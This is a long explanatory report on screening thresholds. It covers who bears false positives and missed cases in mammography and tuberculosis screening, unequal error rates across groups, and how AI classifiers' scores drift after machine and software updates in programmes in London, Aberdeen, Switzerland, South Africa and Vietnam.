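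## Who bears false positives and missed cases

A family that skips an autism evaluation after a false positive avoids some of the burden of that error. But most people flagged by screening get further tests, and the best evidence of what happens to them comes from mammography, where researchers have followed recalled women for years. The people affected by false positives and missed cases rarely have a say in setting the threshold.

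### False positives over ten years of mammograms

A woman's chance of a false positive is fairly small at one screen, but it adds up over repeated screens. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) used nearly 3 million mammograms from 903,495 American women to estimate the chance of at least one false positive in ten years. The study left out each woman's first mammogram, which is the most likely to produce a false positive.

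| At least one false-positive | Every year, standard | Every year, 3D | Every two years, standard | Every two years, 3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 56.3% | 49.6% | 38.1% | 35.7% |
| Recommendation for an early repeat check | 17.8% | 16.6% | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Recommendation for a biopsy | 11.7% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

Screening half as often prevents far more false positives than switching to three-dimensional imaging does.

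European programmes recall fewer women than US ones. *Breast Cancer Incidence After a False-Positive Mammography Result* reports a false-positive rate of about 2.5% per screen in Europe and 11% in the US, and reports that about one European woman in five has at least one false positive in ten screens. The effect of a small change in threshold also accumulates over repeated screens. If a lower threshold raised the rate per screen from 2.5% to 3.5%, and screens were independent, the chance of at least one false positive in ten screens would rise from 22% to 30%.

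In England, about 65,000 women a year have a false positive, according to *Healthcare professionals' experiences of caring for women with false‐positive screening test results*. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* estimates that 3% of European women who attend every two years from 50 to 69 have a biopsy because of a false positive. It also cites British data in which 2.3% of women with a false positive had a lumpectomy, an operation to remove the suspicious area.

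### How long the distress lasts

Brodersen and Siersma (2013), in *Long-term psychosocial consequences of false-positive screening mammography*, recruited 454 Danish women with abnormal mammograms, some of whom had cancer, and, for each of them, two women with normal results. The women answered a breast-screening questionnaire five times over three years. Three years after the all-clear, women with false positives still scored worse than women with normal results on all 12 scales, but the difference was statistically significant on only four.

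At six months, the same women reported changes in "existential values" and inner calm as large as those of women with breast cancer. These two scales count change in either direction, as Solbjør, Forsmo and colleagues (2018) explain in *Psychosocial consequences among women with false-positive results after mammography screening in Norway*, so a woman who came to value her life more after a scare would also get a high score. The result shows that false alarms affected these women deeply, but not that all of the effect was bad.

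Solbjør and colleagues gave a Norwegian version of the questionnaire to 99 women with false positives. On an anxiety scale from 0 to 18, these women scored 2.7 points higher than women with normal results when the recall letter arrived, 1.9 points higher after a month and 0.5 points higher after six months. At six months, the two groups still differed clearly only in existential values and breast self-examination. However, fewer than half of the women with abnormal mammograms replied, and only 52 of the 99 were still taking part at six months, so the study could have missed lasting distress in a minority.

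*Systematic review on women's values and preferences concerning breast cancer screening* suggests that studies disagree because some use questionnaires about breast screening and others measure general anxiety. This can't be the whole explanation, since the Danish and Norwegian studies used the same questionnaire and still disagreed. The review cites British evidence that distress depends on how invasive the follow-up tests are. A programme that counts every false positive as equally bad therefore probably overstates the harm of a few extra X-rays and understates the harm of a biopsy.

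The effects of a false positive vary from woman to woman. Gram, Lund and Slenker (1990), in *Quality of life following a false positive mammogram*, interviewed 126 women in Norway 18 months after a false positive. Of these women, 29% were anxious about breast cancer, compared with 13% of women with normal results. Seven called the false positive the worst thing that had ever happened to them, while most remembered it as one of many minor stresses. Of the 30 who had a biopsy, 8 had breast pain and 10 had less sexual sensitivity.

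### Bills and skipped screens

In the US, a false positive can also cost the woman money. Lowry, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Pocket Costs of Diagnostic Breast Imaging Services After Screening Mammography*, note that the Affordable Care Act made nearly all screening mammograms free but let insurers charge for follow-up tests. A woman could accept a free mammogram and then get a bill for further tests because of where the recall threshold was set.

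These charges seem to deter some women from having follow-up tests. In *Patient Cost-Sharing and Utilization of Breast Cancer Diagnostic Imaging*, Hughes, Espinoza and colleagues (2023) found that among 230,845 insured women who had a mammogram in 2016, those whose plans charged more out of pocket had significantly fewer follow-up tests. *Redefining Cancer Screening Coverage* cites a study in which women whose insurance switched to a high deductible (the amount a patient pays before insurance contributes) had later imaging, biopsies and chemotherapy than women who kept a low one. Charging for follow-up can therefore cause a cancer to be missed even when screening correctly flagged it.

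*Insurance Coverage Updates* (Pushkin, 2026) reports that since 1 January 2026, plans that comply with the Affordable Care Act have had to cover the imaging and pathology needed to complete screening for women at average risk. The American Cancer Society Cancer Action Network (2026) warns that insurers interpret the requirements differently, which can still leave gaps in coverage.

False positives also affect whether women return for screening. *Association Between False-Positive Results and Return to Screening Mammography* (2024) covers 3.5 million American mammograms. After a normal result, 76.9% of women returned within 9 to 30 months. The table shows the adjusted drop in this rate after a false positive.

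| What the false positive led to | Drop in the share returning |
|---|---|
| More images only | 1.9 percentage points |
| Recommendation for a biopsy | 10.0 percentage points |
| Recommendation for an early repeat check | 15.9 percentage points |

Attendance fell by 20 to 25 points among Asian and Hispanic women after a recommendation for an early repeat check. Some women may have gone to clinics outside the study, and others may have skipped routine screening because they had already had a mammogram at their early check. But *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral* reports lower attendance in the Netherlands, the UK and Canada too. In the 1990 Norwegian interviews, 98% of women with false positives said they would attend again, so intentions may not predict behaviour well.

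Women with false positives also have a higher risk of breast cancer over the next ten years than other screened women, so skipping later screening is riskier for them than average. A threshold low enough to find an extra cancer this year may therefore contribute to a missed one later, and studies that count errors from only one screening round will not include that missed cancer.

### What a missed case costs

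Interval cancers, which appear before the next screen is due, give some idea of how serious missed breast cancers are. *The impact of the BreastScreen NSW transition from film to digital mammography* (Farber, Houssami and colleagues, 2025) reports that an Australian programme using digital mammography found 6.11 cancers per 1,000 screens, and that there were another 2.84 interval cancers per 1,000. About 90% of the interval cancers were invasive, compared with 79% of those found at screening. Some of the interval cancers will not have been visible at the previous screen, so no threshold could have caught them.

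Other missed cancers go unnoticed until the next screen. In the British test of Google's mammography system, 789 women had a cancer that screening found only at the following round, about three years later. Kelly and colleagues report that the software flagged 25.1% of them on the earlier mammogram, though only about half of those flags marked the cancer's exact location. Each of these women was diagnosed up to three years late, but nobody would normally tell her so, because her record shows a normal screen followed by one that found cancer.

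False reassurance is harder to measure because no one records the doctor's appointments that people decide not to make. It can also affect people the classifier flags, if a follow-up test misses their disease. In the study of tuberculosis patients' households that Chen and colleagues cite, more than 30% of people with a high X-ray score but a negative routine sputum test were found to have tuberculosis after more intensive testing and follow-up. A programme relying on the routine test would have sent them home, where they could infect the rest of the household.

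### Lawsuits and political crises

Missed cancers can also badly damage a screening programme. In 2018 Vicky Phelan, an Irish woman with terminal cervical cancer, received a €2.5 million settlement from the American laboratory that had reported her 2011 smear test as normal. A review had found the mistake in 2014, but nobody told her until 2017. It then emerged that reviewers had disagreed with the original readings of earlier smears from more than 200 women with cervical cancer, and that most of these women did not know. The head of the health service resigned. The government offered women free repeat tests, which created a backlog of tens of thousands of samples and delayed results for everyone else.

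In 2020, Ireland's Supreme Court upheld damages for another patient, Ruth Morrissey. It accepted, based on expert evidence from the profession, that a screener should not report a smear as clear without "absolute confidence". If that standard is read literally, no useful threshold on a score can meet it, because some people with the disease will score below the threshold (one in ten if the sensitivity is 90%).

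Where a radiologist still reads every image, a patient whose cancer is missed can complain about the radiologist. It is less clear who would be liable if software missed it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so a patient could claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. She would still have to show that the software was defective, which may be difficult if it missed no more cancers than the manufacturer had stated in its documentation. Her complaint would then be about the threshold, and a court would have to decide whether the manufacturer, the hospital or the national programme had chosen it.

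### Who pays, and who finds out

| | False positive | Missed case |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Worry, further tests, sometimes a biopsy or a bill | Later and harsher treatment, sometimes death |
| The family | Travel, time off work, shared worry | Care, lost income and, with tuberculosis, infection |
| The clinic | Appointments and staff time | Complaints, reviews and lawsuits |
| The payer | The follow-up tests | Treatment of more advanced disease, often years later |
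| The software maker | Customers who complain of too many flags | Damage to its reputation and possibly legal claims |

Payers can bear a large share of the burden of false positives. In *Healthcare and Cancer Treatment Costs of Breast Screening Outcomes*, a study of Ontario's publicly funded programme, 46,081 women had false positives and 6,011 had cancer, or nearly eight false positives for each cancer. American insurers have a further reason to consider only immediate costs, because a patient may have changed insurers by the time a missed cancer needs treatment.

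Whoever sets the threshold learns about some harms from false positives and missed cases much sooner than others. A clinic knows its recall rate within weeks but its interval cancers only after years. It may never know that a woman skipped her next screen, that a mother lost a day's pay, or that a man with undiagnosed tuberculosis infected his children in another city.

In Google's trial deployment at two London breast services, the software ran in the background without affecting anyone's care. After about two weeks, it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, and Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold. They wanted the software to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first human reader, and arbitration to stay below 2.5 times its usual level. They used the recall rate because cancer outcomes were not yet available, and they could not assess how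 the software would affect the cost of follow-up clinics and tests. They had information about the burden of flags on the service, but hardly any about the consequences for women.

### Whether blame lowers thresholds and budgets raise them

People often suppose that fear of blame lowers thresholds and budgets raise them. The claim about blame is plausible, because a missed cancer leaves an identifiable patient and an old image on which the tumour may look obvious in hindsight, while a false positive usually ends with a relieved patient who has no reason to sue.

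The evidence that blame changes thresholds is weak. In a survey of American radiologists that Joann Elmore and colleagues published in 2005, more than half said that concern about malpractice had made them recommend more biopsies. But in the radiologists' records, those with more concern or past claims did not have significantly higher recall or false-positive rates. Fear of lawsuits could still have raised everyone's recall rate by a similar amount, which a comparison between radiologists would not detect.

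Ho and colleagues cite American figures in which 4.4% of recalled women had cancer, or about 22 false positives per cancer. In the Netherlands, 29% of referred women had cancer, or about 2.4 false positives per cancer. American radiologists face more lawsuits, which may contribute to the difference. But they also screen younger women, usually without a second reader, so the comparison does not prove that lawsuits lead to more false positives.

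*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that the recall rate at first screens in Ireland's breast programme rose from about 5.5% in 2000 to 10% in 2019. This is weak evidence that the cervical screening crisis changed attitudes, because the crisis came only near the end of that period and new equipment can also raise recalls. Farber and colleagues estimate that recalls rose by 8 per 1,000 screens when the Australian programme switched to digital mammography, then fell back over the following years. Interval cancers did not fall, so the extra recalls burdened healthy women with no sign of fewer missed cases.

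Other evidence shows more directly that capacity affects thresholds. The London researchers raised theirs to limit recalls and arbitration, and the tuberculosis team in Manila raised its threshold partly because extra tests were finding so few cases. But a screening project in Uganda, which began by testing people with X-ray scores of at least 0.5, lowered the threshold to 0.2 and later to 0.1, partly because it had tests available and wanted the data for research. Budgets therefore lead programmes to choose thresholds that produce enough referrals to keep the available staff and machines busy, which doesn't always mean missing more cases.

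### How one threshold affects different groups

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups. Among American women in their forties who have a 3D mammogram every year, Ho and colleagues estimate that 31% of those with almost entirely fatty breasts will have a false-positive recall within ten years, compared with 67% of those with extremely dense breasts.

The overall false-positive rate can stay the same while rising for some people and falling for others. In the Australian programme, it was 52.6 per 1,000 screens with both film and digital mammography. But between film and digital, the rate rose from 95 to 120 per 1,000 for women attending for the first time and fell from 46 to 42 for everyone else.

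The differences are larger in tuberculosis screening. Chen and colleagues cite a pooled analysis in which the sensitivity of two products, CAD4TB and qXR, was 13.4 percentage points lower in people with HIV than in people without it, after adjustment for other characteristics. A third product, Lunit, showed no clear difference. The analysis covered people with symptoms who had sought care, so the gap could be different in community screening. Chen and colleagues also review other studies that found differences in both false positives and missed cases.

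| Groups and software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| With HIV and without, Zambia | 82% and 90% | 65% and 72% |
| Women and men, CAD4TB | 88% and 98% | |
| Past tuberculosis and none, qXR at 0.5 | | 37.3% and 87.3% |

Tuberculosis leaves scars that look like active disease on an X-ray. At a threshold of 0.5, qXR flags about 63 of every 100 people who have had tuberculosis before but do not have it now, compared with 13 of every 100 who have never had it. Someone who has already been through months of treatment is therefore nearly five times as likely to face a false alarm. (The estimate for past tuberculosis is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 28.5% to 47.7%, and the group included some people still on treatment.)

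People with HIV have the opposite problem, because advanced HIV can make tuberculosis look less typical on an X-ray. In the Zambian study, the classifier performed worse for them on both measures, so changing their threshold could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Chen and colleagues argue that people with HIV at high risk of tuberculosis should have access to diagnostic tests whatever their X-ray score. WHO recommends starting with both a molecular test and a urine test for people with HIV who have symptoms, are seriously ill or have advanced disease.

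### The breast-screening subgroup results

Kelly and colleagues compared the Google system with the first human reader across groups defined by age, ethnicity, breast density and local deprivation. They found no systematic disparities in the 115,973 women they studied. This is encouraging, but some groups contained very few cancers.

Women of mixed ethnicity had only 21 cancers. In this group, the software's sensitivity was 4.8 percentage points lower than the human reader's, a difference of one cancer. In one of the ten deprivation groups, the software's sensitivity was 7 points higher than the reader's, but the confidence interval ran from 10 points lower to 24 points higher. The software did not pass the test for being no more than 5 points worse than the reader in either group, but both results are weak evidence about whether a real difference exists.

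The researchers estimate that they would need 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. Even a national programme might take years to collect that many from a small ethnic group, particularly since the researchers found that clinics' records of ethnicity are often incomplete. The study also excluded women who had no later screen to confirm that they were healthy, which may have removed some of the women with the poorest access to care.

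The analysis mainly tests whether the software does worse than a radiologist for any group. If radiologists already miss more cancers in one group and the software misses just as many, the software would pass. To assess how errors are distributed among women, a programme also needs to compare the groups with each other.

The study found one clear difference, between first-time attenders and everyone else. At first screens, the software flagged 7.1% of women and the human reader 11.8%. At later screens, judging from the overall figures, the software flagged roughly 6.4% and the reader about 4.5%. Adopting the software at this threshold would therefore move some false alarms from women new to screening to women who have attended before. This may be worthwhile, since a bad first experience could put a woman off screening for decades, but the study was not designed to assess whether it is.

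### Why equal thresholds give unequal errors

A screening programme generally cannot apply the same threshold to everyone and also give every group the same chance of a missed case or false alarm, although both seem fair. This conflict can arise even when a classifier gives perfectly calibrated probabilities, because groups can have different mixtures of risk.

| Probability of disease | People in group 1 | Cases in group 1 | People in group 2 | Cases in group 2 |
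|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 160 | 8 |
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 800 | 8 |

If the programme flags everyone with a risk of at least 10%, it finds 40 of the 48 cases in group 1 (83%) but only 8 of the 24 in group 2 (33%). It also flags 17% of the healthy people in group 1 and 3% of those in group 2. The error rates differ even though the classifier treats people with the same risk identically, because a larger share of group 2's cases occur in people who seem to be at low risk.

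Lowering group 2's threshold to 5% would raise its sensitivity to 67%, but each extra case found would bring 19 false positives, above the limit of 9 implied by a 10% threshold. People in group 1 with a 5% risk would still get no test. Equal thresholds and equal error rates can both hold if the groups have the same distribution of risk or if the classifier makes no mistakes, but neither condition is likely.

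Setting a separate threshold for each group generally can't equalise both false positives and missed cases. Two tuberculosis products were compared in people with and without past tuberculosis, at thresholds that gave about 90% sensitivity in each group. Specificity was about 60% in people without past tuberculosis and 22% to 24% in people with it, so false positive rates were much higher among people who had had the disease before.

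### Separate thresholds in Uganda

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, tested separate thresholds on data from 52,835 people screened with qXR. The same raw score indicated different risks in different groups. A man with a score of 0.52 had about the same risk of tuberculosis as a woman with a score of 0.81. For each group, the researchers found the score at which about 2% of people would test positive, or 50 tests per case.

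| | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Men aged 15 to 39 | 0.47 |
| Men aged 40 or over | 0.53 |
| Women aged 15 to 39 | 0.52 |
| Women aged 40 or over | 0.89 |

The separate thresholds gave a sensitivity of 76.9%, compared with 75.0% for a single threshold of 0.65 with the same specificity, so they found about two more of every 100 cases without adding false positives. The gain was barely statistically significant, and it was smaller and not significant when the researchers set the thresholds at a 1% risk. They also chose and tested the thresholds on the same people, which tends to exaggerate the benefit.

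The aim was to find more cases with a limited number of tests, but pursuing that aim can make error rates less equal. Comparing the published counts at a single threshold of 0.6 with those at 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women, which are close to each sex's equal-risk value, shows this effect.

| | 0.6 for everyone | 0.5 for men, 0.8 for women |
|---|---|---|
| Men tested | 1,353 | 1,593 |
| Men's cases found (of 289) | 241 (83%) | 250 (87%) |
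| Women tested | 856 | 537 |
| Women's cases found (of 93) | 74 (80%) | 70 (75%) |
| All tests | 2,209 | 2,130 |
| All cases found | 315 | 320 |

The separate thresholds find 5 more cases with 79 fewer tests, but the gap in sensitivity between men and women grows from about 4 percentage points to 11. These sensitivity figures exclude cases among people who scored below 0.1, whom the project did not test. There were only 4 cases among the 319 women who scored between the two thresholds, compared with 9 among the 240 men. If the aim is to find as many people with tuberculosis as possible, the tests should go to the men. A programme that promised women the same chance of detection as men would have to test the women instead and would find fewer cases overall.

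Chen and colleagues judge equity by whether each group's sensitivity, burden of referrals and net benefit are acceptable within the available resources, rather than by whether error rates are equal. This avoids making one group worse off just to equalise rates. However, someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and members of a group for which sensitivity is 75% may disagree with a committee that considers this good enough.

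Separate thresholds are better justified when the harm of an error differs between groups. If missing tuberculosis does more harm to someone with advanced HIV, the threshold for that group should be lower, even at the same probability of disease. The Ugandan thresholds do not account for this, because they are based on the assumption that finding a case is worth 50 tests, whoever the patient is.

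More information about each person may help more than a separate cut-off. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that combined the X-ray score with age, sex, HIV status and past tuberculosis, and raised specificity by about five percentage points at 90% sensitivity. For people with past tuberculosis, they suggest comparing the new X-ray with an old one, since an unchanged scar is much less worrying than a new shadow. This could spare many of them a false alarm without raising the threshold, which would risk missing people whose disease has returned.

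## How a fixed threshold changes its effect after deployment

A programme that sets a threshold, whether one for everyone or one for each group, fixes a number on the software's scale. How many healthy people score above that number and how many sick people score below it can still change, which engineers call drift. This can happen when a clinic replaces an X-ray machine, the vendor releases a new version or a different mix of people attends.

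### Why scores move

Most AI software for mammography reads images that the X-ray machine has already processed, for example by sharpening edges and adjusting contrast to suit the human eye. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) collected the settings of 498 UK machines. The machines were of seven models, and each model ran between two and seven versions of the manufacturer's software and used several styles of image processing. One screening unit seems to have had its own style. On Siemens machines, the X-ray dose setting ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. The audit did not measure how these differences affect AI, but it shows that one AI product may have to read images produced in many different ways.

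In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) deliberately set thresholds for three AI systems on Swedish data that didn't match the target population. With thresholds chosen on images from Philips machines and applied to images from GE machines, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers. With thresholds chosen on GE images and applied to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% for one system and to more than five times their previous level for the other two. Leaving out women with the densest breasts when setting the threshold increased false positives by 27% to 35%, although few women are in that group.

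A fixed threshold's effect also depends on who is being screened. Chen and colleagues cite a study of hospital patients in Lima in which the tuberculosis software qXR still caught about 91% of cases but had a specificity of only 32% to 44%, probably because many of the patients had other lung diseases.

### A shift in scores or a loss of ranking

Suppose the programme that screens 100,000 people has chosen threshold B, which flags 3,616 of them. An update to the X-ray machines then raises everyone's score but leaves people in the same order. The same threshold value could now flag the 6,672 people whom threshold A used to flag, although nobody chose to switch to A. Raising the threshold fixes this completely. If the new score is an increasing function g of the old one, a threshold of g(t) flags exactly the people whom t used to flag, and the ROC curve is unchanged.

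*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* describes a nearly pure shift. At a threshold of 10, a mammography product had 90.1% sensitivity and 86.4% specificity on one manufacturer's machines, and 81.8% sensitivity and 89.7% specificity on another's. The AUCs were almost the same, at 0.93 and 0.92.

Changing the threshold cannot, however, fully make up for a loss of ranking ability. Suppose the new machines blur small tumours, so that sensitivity at B's specificity of 97% falls from 80% to 65%. The programme can hold false positives at 2,976 and find 520 cases instead of 640, or it can lower the threshold to recover the other 120 cases and accept more false positives.

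*Performance of federated versus centralized learning for mammography classification* (Ali, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme example. A research model trained on digital mammograms had an AUC of 0.96 on other digital images but 0.52 on scanned film, which is hardly better than guessing. A model that ranks images this badly needs retraining. Modern programmes rarely use film, and the two sets of images also had different kinds of labels, so the result does not predict how far performance would fall in a modern programme.

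A manager can't tell from a change in the number of people flagged which of these problems has occurred, or whether there is a problem. If the disease in the example became twice as common and the classifier worked as before, threshold B would flag 4,232 people instead of 3,616. The cost-based rule would then call for a lower threshold, because lowering it would find more cases for each extra false positive, but a manager who saw only the rise in referrals might raise it.

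### The Google–NHS study

Kelly and colleagues encountered these problems when they moved Google's mammography software from stored images to working clinics. They first tested it on mammograms, mostly from 2015 and 2016, of 115,973 women at five UK screening services. For each service, they used separate, older images to choose the threshold that gave the highest sensitivity the service could tolerate. Across the five services, the software flagged 6.5% of women and the first human reader flagged 5.5%.

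The software flagged 6.3% of women imaged on an older Hologic machine, the Lorad Selenia, but 10.9% of those imaged on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. Only 4,692 women in the study were imaged on the newer machine, so their results had little effect on the overall figure.

The silent London deployment followed at 12 sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The software scored the mammograms of 9,266 women. The starting thresholds came from the 2016 data, and the researchers raised both about two weeks in. The table shows the share of women flagged before and after that change.

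| | First human reader | AI | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, first period | 3.8% | 11.3% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, after the reset | 4.7% | 6.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, first period | 5.3% | 12.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, after the reset | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.3 |

The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 both in the London deployment and in the older data, which suggests that the scores had shifted but still ranked breasts about as well. However, the London figure covers only cancers diagnosed within three months, which human readers had found, so it provides little evidence of whether the software had become worse at spotting cancers that those readers miss.

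Kelly and colleagues attribute the threshold's different effect to several changes over the eight years between the two sets of images. Clinics had bought newer machines, and human readers' specificity had risen, especially at the second service. The mix of women also varied from week to week, with more cancers after the reset than before it. They expect resetting the threshold can correct moderate drift, but a large change in how machines acquire images may require retraining.

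### What the reset rule counted

Cancer outcomes would not be known for years, so the researchers' rule limited the software's flag rate to 2 percentage points above the first reader's. It also limited the predicted arbitration rate to 2.5 times its usual level.

Neither limit requires the software to find a minimum number of cancers. On the older images, it had flagged about 10 more women per 1,000 than the first reader, including 1.8 more with cancer, or about five extra false positives per extra cancer. The rule allows 20 more flags per 1,000 regardless of how many extra cancers are found.

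The rule also makes the software's limit depend on the habits of whoever is reading that month. At the first service, the human reader's rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7%, which raised the AI's limit from 5.8% to 6.7%. With so few women, that rise could easily be chance. The software flagged exactly 6.7%, which met the new limit but would have exceeded the old one. At the second service, the human rate fell, and the software was more than 3 points above its limit. The researchers did not reset the software again before the study ended.

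A difference of 3 points would have mattered in a live service. Kelly and colleagues assume that arbitrating a case takes as much human time as five ordinary readings, so a threshold slightly too low can use up much of the labour the AI was meant to save.

### Mia in Aberdeen

An earlier evaluation in north-east Scotland showed that a threshold can perform badly in a new setting. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023) tested version 2 of Mia, a product from the British company Kheiron, on Aberdeen mammograms from 2016 to 2019. Nobody had tested Mia on this model of X-ray machine before, and at the company's standard threshold of 0.1117, Mia flagged 48.3% of women.

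The researchers gave the vendor 16,204 of the screening examinations, which the vendor used to calculate a threshold of 0.2938 for the site. When the researchers plotted the results by month, they saw the share of women flagged jump on a different date for each machine. The dates matched an update to the machines' own software. Each month, Mia flagged between 8% and 13% of women before the update and between 24% and 39% afterwards. Human readers' results barely changed. The vendor then supplied two thresholds, 0.2712 for images taken before the update and 0.4319 for later ones.

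| 45,444 examinations, 303 cancers | Women flagged | Cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Standard threshold | 21,929 | 298 |
| Two local thresholds | 5,896 | 277 |

Resetting the threshold avoided about 16,000 false positives but meant that Mia missed 21 more cancers, or roughly 760 false positives avoided per additional cancer missed. Few people would prefer the old threshold. But even after the reset, Mia flagged 13.0% of women and found 16 more cancers than the first human reader, who flagged 5.4%. That is over 200 extra false positives per extra cancer found, so a programme could reasonably have chosen a threshold that flagged even fewer women.

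The same service later used version 3 of Mia in real care. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes how it read the mammograms of 10,889 women in 2023. The service paused all changes to its X-ray machines during this period. The vendor advised recalibrating first, but the team lacked the time and could not complete the governance steps, so they used thresholds derived from the older images. The software flagged 14.6% of women, slightly more than in the earlier study.

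The outdated thresholds did little visible harm because senior readers checked the software's flags. They reviewed 1,345 examinations that the software had flagged but routine reading had cleared. They dismissed 96% of these, mostly within 30 seconds, and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. With this review in place, a threshold that is too low mainly wastes readers' time, but one that is too high is harder to notice because nobody rechecks the examinations that the software did not flag.

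### Three machines in one Swiss programme

A threshold can also have different effects within one programme on the same day. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial product on 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St Gallen, which uses three kinds of machine. The product scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers used the Youden index to choose a single threshold of 23 for all the machines together, and then a separate threshold for each kind.

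| | Siemens | Philips | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| Sensitivity at 23 | 90.5% | 65.7% | 90.5% |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 |
| Flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% |
| Sensitivity at own threshold | 87.8% | 77.1% | 90.5% |

Overall, separate thresholds found two more cancers and cut the number of flagged examinations by almost a third. On the Philips machines, the software found four more cancers, with just under 50 extra false positives for each. On the Siemens machines, it missed two more cancers and avoided about 1,250 false positives.

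Blum and colleagues conclude that the software remained poor on Philips machines even with a threshold set for them, and suggest that a programme may have to stop using AI on some devices. They suspect that the software was trained on too few Philips images. They may be right, because two radiologists had found 94.3% of the cancers on those machines. However, there were only 35 cancers, and the Philips threshold, chosen with the Youden index, flagged half as many women as the GE one. A lower threshold would probably have found more of the cancers, so using the Youden index may explain some of the shortfall.

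The Youden index implicitly gave one missed cancer the same weight as 158 false positives on a Siemens machine and 244 on a GE one, because that weight depends on how common cancer is in the data. The researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same women because there were too few cancers to split the data.

### New versions of tuberculosis software

Software updates can shift scores even when the X-ray machines stay the same. In *CAD4TB software updates*, Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) ran three versions of CAD4TB on X-rays of 9,912 people in rural South Africa. The versions had similar AUCs, but the thresholds that came closest to a radiologist's sensitivity of 81% were 40, 47 and 20. The table shows what would happen if a programme kept its threshold at 40.

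| Version | AUC | Threshold matching the radiologist | Sent for a sputum test at 40 | Cases missed at 40 (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 40 | 27.0% | 20 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 47 | 45.9% | 11 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 20 | 10.3% | 33 |

*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* also found that versions 6 and 7 need very different thresholds. A programme that upgraded from version 6 to version 7 without changing its threshold would run about 3,500 fewer tests on these people, which would look like an improvement to the laboratory, but it would miss 22 more cases.

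An update to the South Korean product Lunit raised scores instead. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, used stored X-rays of 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. With the older version, a threshold of 0.217 gave a sensitivity of 90.4% and a specificity of 45.8%. With the newer version, the same threshold gave a sensitivity of 96.4% and a specificity of 23.1%. Raising the threshold to 0.480 returned the sensitivity to 90.4%, with a specificity of 43.2%.

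The newer version had a higher AUC (0.78 versus 0.76), but it was no better than the old one at 90% sensitivity. It improved at other points on the ROC curve, which a programme aiming to catch 90% of cases would not use.

Companies often treat the changes between software versions as trade secrets. Fehr and colleagues want regulators to require companies to disclose the changes and advise users on new thresholds. A change that only makes the software faster may not require a new threshold, but a programme can't tell that from the version number.

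### A reset is a choice about errors

It is tempting to treat a reset as maintenance that returns the software to its proper setting. In Aberdeen, that description was nearly right. With Lunit, it is less so. Keeping the old threshold after the update would have found 17 more cases with 553 more false positives, or about 33 per case. The tuberculosis team in Manila accepted 29 per case and rejected 56. A programme with tests to spare might therefore prefer the accidental setting to the one it had chosen. (The X-rays came mostly from people whose images a radiologist had already found suspicious, so the ratio would be higher in an ordinary screening population.)

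Someone who resets a threshold has to decide whether to restore the old sensitivity, specificity, number of referrals, or exchange rate between missed cases and false positives. After a pure shift in scores, one new threshold restores all four, provided the population is the same. If the software has improved, no single threshold does. Restoring the old sensitivity uses the whole improvement to reduce false positives, while restoring the old specificity uses it all to find more cases. Only restoring the old exchange rate preserves the programme's original judgement, which programmes rarely write down.

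The people running the software tend to restore whichever measure they receive first, as the teams in London and Manila did. In the South African survey behind the CAD4TB comparison, a pilot with 1,090 people led the team to lower the threshold from 60 to 25. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis* explains that the team chose 25 to catch 85% of the X-rays that a radiologist considered abnormal, not 85% of confirmed tuberculosis cases. That target suited a survey meant to find as much disease as possible, but a programme with fewer tests would have needed a different one.

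Vendors often calculate the thresholds because many screening centres lack the data and expertise to set their own. Kheiron supplied the Aberdeen thresholds, and Mia comes with six settings that the company defines. A vendor's analyst who raises a threshold from 0.2938 to 0.4319 is deciding how many cancers the software may miss, but probably thinks of the change as a technical correction.

### Version locking and shadow running

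The simplest protection is to lock the software version so that the vendor cannot change it without the programme's agreement. Chen and colleagues recommend this for tuberculosis screening, along with a plan for returning to the old version if an update goes wrong. Locking the AI does not stop the X-ray machines from changing. Aberdeen postponed updates to its machines for a few months, but a clinic cannot postpone them forever.

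Locking the software version also means going without improvements. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The older version, which the MASAI trial used, gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while the newer version gave that score to 93.5%. A programme that kept the older version would be using weaker software, though with better evidence behind it.

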